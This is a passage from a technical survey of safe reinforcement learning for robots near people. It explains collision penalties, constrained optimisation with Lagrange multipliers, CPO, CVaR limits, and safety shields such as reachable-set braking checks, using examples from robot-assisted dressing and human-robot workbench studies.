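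When the pillars had the 3 cm radius used in training, the arm reached its goal without a collision in 92.5% of episodes. When Hao increased the radius to 4 cm, the success rate fell to 32.9%, and at 5.5 cm it was 9.5%. Making the collision penalty 25 times larger left the average clearance almost unchanged, at 9.9 mm. Making it 50 times larger increased the average clearance to 17.3 mm, but only two of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars.

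A different penalty worked, one that starts 8 cm from a pillar's surface and rises gradually as the arm gets closer. With this term the arm kept 47.9 mm away and still succeeded in 89.4% of episodes with the widest pillars, though its path was about 19% longer. The pillars drifted by only a centimetre or two, so avoiding them is much easier than avoiding a person. But people's arms, like the pillars, vary in thickness, and a penalty that starts at contact leaves no margin for a tracking error.

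### Can any fixed weight guarantee safety?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that it can't. Their subject is cars, but the steps of the argument apply equally to a robot arm:

1. Training maximises the expected return. An accident with probability $p$ and penalty $r$ changes that expectation by only $-pr$.
2. The other rewards are bounded, say between −1 and 1 per run. If $pr$ is tiny by comparison, a reckless policy that completes the task more often can beat a careful one. To rule out an accident rate of $p$, the penalty must be much larger than $1/p$.
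3. With such a penalty, the variance of the return grows as $pr^2$. For an accident rate of one in a billion, the penalty has to be far above a billion and the variance is greater still, so the estimates that steer training are mostly noise.
4. On average, the algorithm also needs about $1/p$ runs to encounter a single accident.

They conclude that training a system only on expected reward can't ensure safety without causing a serious variance problem. They therefore take safety out of the learning. A network makes decisions such as whether to give way, and a conventional planner turns each decision into a trajectory under hard constraints.

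The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that a large enough penalty is hard to learn from, not that no adequate penalty exists. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that one exists in a deterministic system, provided that failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable. With any penalty above some finite threshold, every path that ends in failure is worth less than staying safe, so every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can.

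Massiani and colleagues note that engineers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that it can become extremely large when harm follows long after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps between the mistake and the harm, discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the value of the mistaken action by a factor of about 190.

People are not deterministic either, and near them even the most careful policy may carry some risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of harm. When the rewards for the task lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, they derive a sufficient penalty of about

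$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a $D$ of 100 steps, the penalty is 200 if $C$ is 1, but 20,000 if $C$ is 0.01. A robot beside someone who moves unpredictably has only partial control over whether they collide, so it needs a large penalty. In a small simulated test, larger penalties slowed learning.

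A more practical approach is to combine the penalty with a shield rather than seek a guarantee from the penalty alone. The engineer makes the penalty rise before any harm occurs, as Hao did, so the robot can learn from ordinary runs. The shield then handles the unsafe actions that remain.

In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vu and Liu (2026) combined a penalty and a safety filter in a wheeled robot that accompanies a walking person. The penalty for coming too close to an obstacle is 200, against a reward of at most 50 for staying near the person. The robot can earn the 50 again at every step, so four steps at the maximum reward offset one penalty, and the penalty is not the "absolute safety override" they call it. But the filter also corrects the robot's velocity to keep it out of the person's intimate space. The whole system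 succeeded in 86% of 50 simulated trials, compared with 62% for an earlier reinforcement learning method. Some of the failures happened because the robot cautiously stopped or took a long detour and lost the person.

This reply is convincing as engineering, but any guarantee in these designs comes from the shield and the assumptions behind it, not from the penalty. A good penalty probably makes the shield intervene less often.

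Fixed weights have a different problem when the engineer can accept some risk. Suppose one collision in 1,000 runs is tolerable on the route past the chair. The robot could then take the shortcut on one run in ten, for an average return of 10.2 before any penalty. No weight reliably produces this behaviour. With a weight below 200 the robot always takes the shortcut, above 200 it never does, and at exactly 200 every mix of the two routes has the same average return after the penalty. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a non-zero risk limit.

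Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also object to penalty weights on grounds of accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when a stated limit is raised. They accept fixed weights for preferences, which for a robot might include smooth movement, but want non-negotiable requirements written into the training problem as explicit limits.

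## Limits on expected harm during training

In the example of the robot and the chair, no penalty weight reliably made the robot take the shortcut on one run in ten, even if that was exactly the risk the engineer would accept. The usual alternative keeps harm out of the reward. At each step the robot receives a second number, the *cost*, and the engineer sets a limit on how much cost is acceptable. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

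$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected discounted sum of the costs, and $d$ is the limit. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. For example, *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses one cost that is 1 when the robot's body collides with something and another that is 1 when a box drawn around its tool comes too close to an obstacle.

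Discounting makes a collision late in a run count for less than an early one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) avoided this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by summing undiscounted costs over fixed-length runs, and the examples below do the same.

An engineer who sets a fixed penalty for each collision controls the number of collisions only indirectly. The engineer can instead limit the expected number of collisions, and training then has to find a penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

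### The Lagrangian and its two updates

PPO and SAC maximise a single quantity, so the limit has to become part of that quantity. The standard way is the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the penalty per unit of cost. To see why this works, we can imagine an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, $\lambda = 0$ minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, which then equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

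Training approximates this contest by alternating between the two sides:

1. Run the current policy for a while and estimate its average cost.
2. Change the multiplier to $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K(J_C - d)\bigr)$, where $K$ sets the step size. The price goes up if the cost was over the limit and down if it was under.
3. Improve the policy with the usual algorithm, but replace the advantage of each action with $\hat{A}_R - \lambda \hat{A}_C$, its advantage in reward minus the price times its advantage in cost.

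SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives example settings of 25 for the cost limit, 0.001 for the starting multiplier and 0.035 for the step size. If an episode has a cost of 50, the rule in step 2 raises the multiplier to about 0.88. The library then divides the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge changes to the network.

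### The shortcut under a limit

On the route past the chair, the detour has a return of 10 and causes no collisions, while the shortcut has a return of 12 but leads to one collision in 100 runs. Suppose the engineer sets a limit of 0.002 collisions per run, or one in 500. If the robot takes the shortcut on a share $q$ of its runs, its average return is $10 + 2q$ and it averages $q/100$ collisions per run. It stays within the limit if $q$ is at most 0.2. Since the return grows with $q$, the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on one run in five, for an average return of 10.4.

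The Lagrangian for this choice is

$$\mathcal{L} = 10 + 0.002\,\lambda + q\left(2 - \frac{\lambda}{100}\right)$$

When $\lambda$ is below 200, the bracket is positive and the robot does best by always taking the shortcut. The cost is then 0.01, which is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 200, the robot does best by never taking the shortcut, so the cost is zero and $\lambda$ falls. $\lambda$ can therefore settle only at 200, where both routes are worth the same.

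This is the break-even penalty from before, but the engineer didn't have to know it. If the reward for speed later rises so that the shortcut earns 14, the multiplier moves to 400 and the robot still takes the shortcut one run in five. The multiplier also measures how much tightening the limit reduces performance. With the original reward, lowering the limit by 0.001 collisions per run lowers the best return by 0.2.

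At a multiplier of 200, the Lagrangian is the same for every $q$, so it doesn't favour taking the shortcut in one run in five. If each policy update found the exact best response, the robot would switch between always and never taking the shortcut. The multiplier would rise by $0.008K$ in each round with the shortcut and fall by $0.002K$ in each round without it, so a fifth of the rounds would use the shortcut. The limit would hold on average over training, but the final policy would take the shortcut either every time or never. Real networks change in smaller steps, which makes the switching less abrupt but doesn't necessarily end it.

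A limit also does not make rare collisions easier to learn from. Even a policy exactly at the limit of 0.002 collisions per run would complete 100 runs without a collision 82% of the time. The multiplier would fall after most batches of that size and jump after the others, whether or not the policy had changed.

### What an average limit permits

A robot that makes 100 runs a day under this limit may hit someone about every five days. That could be acceptable if the collisions are brushes against a sleeve. But the limit also doesn't control how collisions are spread among workers. Suppose the robot passes five workers equally often and takes the shortcut only past one of them. That worker faces an average of one collision per 100 runs past them and the other four face none, yet the average across all runs is still 0.002 collisions per run.

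Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found this pattern in a simulated double-pendulum balancing task. Policies trained with a multiplier or with CPO favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some individual runs were about as unsafe as those of a policy trained without any limit. The environment was deterministic, so the differences between runs came from the policy and the starting position, not from chance. The engineer could add a separate limit for each worker, but would have to anticipate the problem.

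### CPO and the trust region

A multiplier changes gradually, so the policies along the way can break the limit even if the last one doesn't. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes a method, CPO, that tries to keep every policy during training within the limit. At each update it looks for a new policy $\pi$ near the current one, $\pi_k$, by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{A}_R\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{A}_C\bigr]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

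The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. This prediction is accurate only if the two policies visit similar situations. The second condition therefore keeps $D$, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ (the average KL divergence), below a small number $\delta$. The policies that satisfy it form the *trust region*. CPO recalculates the multiplier that weights cost against reward at every update, instead of carrying over an out-of-date one. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

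The paper proves that after an update the cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ were only 0.01, the bound would allow 14 collisions per run, against a limit of 0.002. It is a worst case, and the practical algorithm also relies on approximations, so the evidence for CPO is mainly experimental.

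The original tests provided good evidence for CPO. One task rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle, while a cost limit was meant to keep them inside a narrower zone. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit. With an ordinary multiplier, a four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In two tasks with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce return.

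CPO did less well in later comparisons. Stooke and colleagues cite tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards on the way to a goal. In those tests, plain multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. In the comparison by Mulkana and colleagues, CPO completed only a third of the pickups.

### Why multipliers overshoot

The multiplier rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call *integral control*. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in five successive rounds. With a step size of 1 and a start at zero, the multiplier goes 4, 7, 9, 10, 10. It is at its highest when the violation reaches zero, so the policy keeps getting more cautious, the cost drops well below the limit, and the multiplier slowly falls. Once the multiplier is low enough for the robot to take risks, the cost rises toward another violation.

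Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks. A larger step size for the multiplier shortened the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes, so the robot was often learning only to avoid hazards, and its return fell. A very small step size doesn't help either. The existing convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but a slow multiplier leaves time for many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

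Their correction is a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I \sum \Delta + K_D\,[\text{rise in cost}]_+\Bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the latest excess over the limit. The proportional term responds to $\Delta$ immediately and shrinks with it. In the example above, with $K_P = 2$ and $K_I = 1$, the multiplier goes 12, 13, 13, 12, 10, so it is already falling when the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term acts whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit, so it can prevent a violation. The sum is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once the cost is steady at the limit, and without a penalty the robot would go back to the shortcut.

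In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations while the return stayed high over a wide range of step sizes. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons. These runs lasted up to tens of millions of steps, so even the reduced number of violations during training was far higher than anyone would accept near a person.

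### How often policies still break their limits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the performance of PID control depends heavily on the values of $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, and that values which suit one task rarely suit another. Their rule estimates how the cost drifts as the policy changes and corrects the multiplier for that drift. In their tests, it reduced violation rates by up to 74%, the size of violations by 89% and average costs by 67%.

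The method trains smoothly partly because it relaxes the target at first. The target starts at the untrained policy's level of expected harm and tightens gradually, so the method deliberately permits violations of the final limit early in training. This is reasonable in a simulator but unsuitable when the robot trains near a person.

Tuning is harder when there are several limits. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with multiple constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steady near their limits. A robot near people will usually have several limits, for example on force, distance and joint torque.

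Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, keep the multiplier and add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\bigl[J_C - d\bigr]_+^2$$

In the shortcut example, this partly fixes the problem at $\lambda = 200$. Taking the shortcut anywhere from never to one time in five still gives the same total, but taking it more often now lowers the total. The squared term can't enforce the limit by itself, because it penalises small violations only lightly. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 100{,}000$, the robot would do best at 0.004 collisions per run, double the limit. Ding and colleagues also damp the multiplier according to how fast the cost is changing. They report safer behaviour and higher reward than comparable methods in simulation, including reaching with a seven-jointed arm, and lower peak contact forces when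 a real robot assembled gears without further training.

Violations become rarer once training is over. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares a new method with CPO, PPO with a multiplier and several others on four simulated navigation tasks. The new method had the lowest average violation rate on three of them, and on two the rate was below 0.5% of episodes. On one of those two, another method violated the constraint in 6.56% of episodes but had about 7% higher return. On another task, the new method's caution reduced its reward by more. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a robot that makes 100 runs a day would violate the constraint every other day.

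Results also depend heavily on the task. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) counts an algorithm as safe in an environment if its cost stays under 25. PPO without any safety term was safe in 12% of the environments, and PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward was safe in 50%. With the cost subtracted, the share ranged from 88% in one group of environments to 25% in another, so good results on one set of tasks are weak evidence that a method will be safe on others.

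*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) tested whether the limits or the ordinary reward produced the safe behaviour. The researchers trained a simulated robot that walks and uses an arm, then removed constraints one at a time. The robot violated one soft constraint 6.45% of the time with that constraint in place and 52.91% of the time without it. The limits clearly change what the robot learns, though it still violates soft constraints regularly. The trained robot broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%.

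### Limits on the worst outcomes

One way to tighten an average limit is to apply it only to the worst runs. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of a stated worst share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \min_{\nu}\left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, X - \nu)\bigr]\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1% of runs, and the best $\nu$ is the cost at which that worst 1% begins. Suppose one robot brushes against someone in one run in 10, at a cost of 1, and another hits someone hard in one run in 100, at a cost of 10. Both have an average cost of 0.1, but their averages over the worst 1% of runs are 1 and 10. Only the first robot meets a CVaR limit of 2.

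A CVaR limit only helps if the cost reflects severity. If every collision counts as 1, the CVaR over the worst 1% of runs is the collision rate multiplied by 100, as long as that rate is below 1%. A CVaR limit of 0.002 would then allow the shortcut on one run in 500, instead of the one in five allowed by an ordinary limit of 0.002. Lowering the ordinary limit would achieve the same result.

The worst runs are also scarce. A batch of 1,000 runs contains only ten from the worst 1%, so an algorithm has to learn from very little data or rely on a network's prediction of the tail, as the established method Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC) does. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the network underestimates the tail early in training, the multiplier stays too low, which leads to violations. Its method sets the multiplier from the measured costs of completed episodes, which avoids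 that error but responds only after the harm has happened. According to *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in complex environments WCSAC can fail to find any policy that meets the risk limit.

### A budget the robot can see

A limit on the average of many runs doesn't tell the robot how to act in the middle of one. Suppose it may press on a person's arm for ten seconds in total while helping them. If its state contains only positions, it can't tell whether it has used one second or nine. Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

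$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the cost's discount factor $\gamma_c$ to 1, so each cost is subtracted from the remaining budget $z$. The robot receives its normal reward while $z$ is at least zero, and a large penalty $n$ at every step once the budget is overspent. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC can train the policy without a multiplier. The robot can then work freely while it has budget left and become careful as the budget runs out. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget from the policy in the double-pendulum task, it acted cautiously, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse.

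The method aims to keep every run within budget with probability one. Any budget below one collision would then rule out the shortcut. But the proof needs an infinite penalty and at least one policy that never exceeds the budget. Such a policy may not exist near people, and in practice the penalty $n$ is finite, so the robot can again trade a collision for a higher return. It would still take the shortcut if exceeding the budget lowered its return by less than 200. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unsafe runs, but some came back at 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

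In a pendulum task, Sauté versions of three algorithms kept every test run within budget, while the multiplier methods and CPO did not. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs broke the limit, and in some others the robot was too careful to do the task well. Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and did 100 test runs after each training run. Even 500 clean test runs would be compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%, so the tests can't establish "probability one". In *CRAX*, Sauté PPO met the limit in two environments but otherwise behaved much like PPO with no safety term. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training.

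The engineer can change the budget after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within new budgets without retraining, whereas a multiplier method would normally need retraining.

### Helping a person get dressed

All of these methods assume that the robot can measure the cost while it trains. Physical contact makes this difficult. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with a robot arm that pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm. A simulator can show roughly where the cloth is, but it can't accurately predict how hard the cloth pulls on the skin. A robot could therefore keep to a force limit in the simulator and exceed it on a real person.

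The team therefore trained two models separately. They used SAC in simulation to train a policy that uses observations of the garment and the arm to cover as much of the arm as possible. They also trained a network to predict the force that each movement would cause, using 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. The force limit applies only when the robot is working, not while the policy is being trained. The robot samples a set of possible movements, discards those with a predicted force above the limit, and carries out the remaining one that the policy rates most likely.

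Before the trials with people, the team compared this design with others in simulation. They trained in one simulator and used a second, with different physics, as a stand-in for the real world:

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Mean force above the limit | Training runs in second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force filter | 0.74 | 2.65 | 225 |
| Vision only | 0.77 | 45.45 | 0 |
| Vision and force, penalty in the reward | 0.58 | 7.51 | 7,987 |
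| Vision and force, SAC with a multiplier | 0.52 | 4.83 | 8,278 |
| Vision policy plus learned correction, penalty in the reward | 0.77 | 24.60 | 8,190 |

Forces are in the simulator's own units, and the limit is 40. The third and fourth rows give a fairly direct comparison between penalizing force and limiting it, since both policies receive the same observations. The limit reduced the excess force by about a third, and the robot dressed slightly less of the arm. Results varied a lot between trials, so the difference in dressing may be noise. The filter did better than both policies with far less data from the second simulator, largely because predicting a force is easier than learning a policy.

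Ten new people, aged 19 to 36, then took part in 240 trials. Each wore a hospital gown and a cardigan in two arm poses, and tried three methods twice each for every combination of garment and pose. The force limit was 5.4 newtons, about a ninth of the limit in the ContactRL study. The team based this limit on the forces in earlier successful trials and thought it would be comfortable. A separate rule ended a trial if the force went above 15 newtons.

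With the filter, the robot dressed 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for each of the two versions without it. The mean force above the limit was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.39 and 0.34. Participants typically agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable, and they rated the filter significantly higher than either alternative. Limiting the force also improved the dressing, because high forces often meant the cloth had caught on the arm. Safety and performance mostly coincided here, unlike in the shortcut example, where safety reduced the return.

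The limit still didn't always hold. At about 4% of steps, every movement the robot sampled had a predicted force above the limit, so it carried out the one with the lowest predicted force. The predictions could also be slightly wrong. And a mean of 0.089 newtons is consistent with a short, much harder pull, since one step at about 4.5 newtons and 49 with no force would produce the same mean.

Participants also had to keep their arms still, which many people who need help with dressing can't do. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, tested the filter on moving arms in simulation. It barely helped, covering 37% of the upper arm compared with 36% for vision alone, because the force now depended on where the person moved next. Their own policy covered 64%. They had trained it further on recorded data, with the measured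 force as an input and a penalty in the reward for excessive force. For the real robot, that data came from 192 trials with eight people.

In a study with 12 new participants, who moved their arms as if to scratch their head or reach into a pocket, this policy dressed 85% of the arm over 168 trials. Participants also rated it higher than the filter. The better method for moving arms thus returned to a fixed penalty on force, with a hard stop at 18 newtons. Constrained training can still be used where a simulator measures the constrained quantity well, and SafeVLA has applied it to a vision-language-action model.

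## Shields that override unsafe actions

A *shield*, also called a safety filter, is a check outside the policy that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. It works from the first step of training. Penalties and cost limits change what a policy tends to do, but they don't check each action before the robot takes it.

A shield needs a rule for which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) defines this rule as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if a calculation has verified action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The calculation must never accept a harmful action, though it may reject harmless ones. It must also ensure that the robot will still have a verified action in whatever state comes next. These checks require a model that covers everything the robot and the people around it might do. Without such a model,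 a shield may still prevent many collisions, but nobody can prove that it prevents all of them.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields into three types. Suppose a gripper slides left and right along a table at up to 1 m/s, with a person at each end. The policy picks 0.8 m/s to the right, but the shield's safety check accepts only speeds up to 0.5 m/s in either direction.

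*Replacement* discards the policy's choice and substitutes a verified action. This can be a random one from the safe range or a fixed failsafe action, such as braking. *Projection* uses the verified action closest to the original choice:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\; \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a}) = 1$$

Here that means 0.5 m/s to the right. ContactRL's energy shield works in much the same way.

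*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy gives fast, medium and slow movement probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only medium and slow pass the safety check. Masking removes fast movement and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of actions to fit the safe range, so a chosen speed of 0.8 m/s could become 0.4 m/s.

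The type of shield also affects what the robot experiences in training. Projection changes every speed above 0.5 m/s to exactly 0.5 m/s, so the robot tries the edge of the safe range much more often than the middle. With failsafe replacement, the robot brakes often. Masking preserves the policy's own pattern of exploration, but the shield must compute a large part of the safe set before every choice, which is hard for an arm with many joints. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies with hard guarantees, but only three involved robot arms, and none of those three used masking.

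In their own tests, on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, all three types prevented every violation, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Neither task involves people. Near people, there is a more practical reason to prefer replacement, because when the safe set takes too long to compute, replacing an unsafe action with a failsafe one is the only feasible option.

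### A braking path for every step

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a failsafe shield for a six-joint robot arm on a workbench. Every 200 milliseconds, a policy trained with SAC picks a nearby posture for the arm to move toward. The shield runs a check every 4 milliseconds, or about 50 times per action.

The shield uses two trajectories. The *intended trajectory* leads to the posture that the policy picked, with gentle acceleration. The *failsafe trajectory* brings the arm to a complete stop as hard as the motors allow, without leaving the intended path. Each check has four steps:

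1. The shield takes the next short piece of the intended trajectory and attaches a failsafe trajectory to its end.
2. It computes the robot's reachable set up to the moment the arm has stopped.
3. It computes the person's reachable set for the same period by letting every body part move from its measured position in any direction at up to 2 m/s.
4. If the two sets don't overlap, the robot carries out the piece. If they do, it follows the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check.

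To do this quickly, the shield builds both sets from *capsules*, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. A line segment and a radius define each capsule, and two capsules overlap only if the distance between their segments is less than the sum of their radii. Each verification took an average of half a millisecond on a laptop. The capsules are larger than the arm and the body they enclose, and this extra size can cause needless stops but can't make the shield miss a collision.

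The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later step it has a failsafe trajectory that passed the check. If the next piece of the intended trajectory also passes, the robot carries it out and gains a new failsafe trajectory that begins where the piece ends. If the next piece fails, the robot follows the failsafe trajectory it already has. Either way, it still has a verified way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later step.

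This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network as well as a trained one. The guarantee is that the arm will have stopped before anyone can touch it, though a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

### How much room the robot needs

A simple case shows how far the robot has to stay from a person. Suppose the arm moves straight toward someone at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $b$, while the person approaches at up to $v_h$. If the position measurement is $t_d$ seconds old and may be wrong by $e$, the gap has to be at least

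$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v_h\left(\frac{v}{b} + t_d\right) + e$$

At 1 m/s with braking at 5 m/s², the arm takes 0.2 seconds and 0.1 m to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.32 m in that time, so the gap must be 0.42 m plus an allowance for sensing. A delay of 50 milliseconds and an error of 2 cm would bring it to 0.52 m. If the person approaches at 2 m/s, as Thumm and Althoff assume, the gap before the allowance is 0.50 m.

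Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so the robot can shorten it a lot by slowing down. At 0.5 m/s it needs 0.185 m before the allowance, less than half as much. If the robot is moving away from the person, its own braking distance doesn't count.

Frequent checks also keep the required gap small. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to verify 200 milliseconds of normal movement plus the braking. The robot would then travel 0.3 m and the person 0.64 m, so the gap would have to be 0.94 m. Checking every 4 milliseconds adds only a centimetre or two to the original 0.42 m.

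### What the shielded robot learned

Thumm and Althoff trained the policy with and without the shield in the Gazebo simulator, for 6,000 episodes each. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and using a wrench. Between episodes, the recording shifted by up to 20 cm in each horizontal direction and by up to a second in time.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random postures. It collided dangerously with the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and about 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The shield therefore did little harm to performance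 in this task, largely because many of the missed goals were unreachable anyway.

In the second experiment, the person stood in the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded arm hit them in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes at the end, and it didn't learn to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go round the person. This is likely because a collision ended the episode before the unshielded arm could explore beyond the person, while the shielded arm could stop and then try another direction.

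The unshielded policy may have been a weak baseline. It lost one point for every step that didn't reach the goal and nothing extra for a collision, so an arm that couldn't find the goal might lose fewer points by hitting the person early than by carrying on. Thumm and Althoff also tried a high penalty for collisions and more frequent actions, but neither improved training. The second experiment shows that a shield can help a robot learn, but not how well a carefully tuned unshielded policy would have done. Because it used a single recording of one person, it also provides little evidence of how the learned detour would work around people who move differently.

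### The SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues developed the SARA shield from this design to reduce waiting at a shared table. It keeps the two trajectories and the reachable sets but accepts some overlaps. If contact is possible, the arm may continue as long as its kinetic energy at the moment of contact would be below a limit. That limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot's surface and whether the contact is clamped or free.

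The shield therefore has to prove that a contact would be free before it can use the more generous limit. It starts by assuming that clamping is possible wherever the person's reachable set touches both the robot and a fixed surface, or two parts of the robot. It then rules out cases in which

- the gap is wider than the body part, based on measurements that only 5% of people exceed,
- every point on that part of the robot is moving away from the surface, or
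- the robot's construction prevents the two parts from closing on anything.

In the second case, checking only the closest point isn't enough, because the tip of a robot arm can move away from a table while its elbow comes down on someone's hand. The shield also treats body parts that might touch each other as one larger part, because two hands on top of each other can get trapped in a gap too wide to trap one. The combined part gets the lowest of the individual energy limits.

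The energy calculation is conservative because it compares the limit with the full kinetic energy of the moving links rather than the share that would go into the tissue. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg may therefore hit a hand at no more than about 0.48 m/s, even in open space, where the simple collision model allowed 1.4 m/s.

Even so, the arm made 92.6% of its unrestricted movement in tests with replayed recordings of people at tabletop tasks, compared with 59.2% under the shield that stops before contact. With a real arm and a live user, the figures were 93.7% and 55.9%. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path in these tests, so they measure how much the shield slows a robot down, not how it affects learning. The people in the recordings had worked beside a stationary robot, so they weren't reacting to its movement.

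When Thumm and colleagues turned off the distinction between clamped and free contact, the arm made only 82.3% of its movement. The drop makes sense for sharp tools, whose limits are much higher in free contact. But they report the same drop for a blunt tool, whose listed limits are identical for both types of contact, so the limits alone can't explain the drop.

The team also measured contact forces by pressing the arm against a certified force sensor, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. They tested each combination five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. No ISO standard sets force limits for the sharp shapes, so the team calculated them from the energy limits. The shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate force sensor on the tool stopped the arm within 100 milliseconds. The team entered the position of the "body part" by hand, so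 these tests assume perfect tracking.

To test free contact, the team had the arm strike a pendulum and used the height of its swing to work out how much energy the pendulum received. That energy was always below the shield's limit. But a pendulum receives at most the energy the arm had, and less if the collision isn't perfectly elastic, as the team suspected was the case at higher speeds. The result supports the claim that little energy reaches the person, but it can't confirm that the arm itself was under its limit.

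### Energy limits in a motor factory

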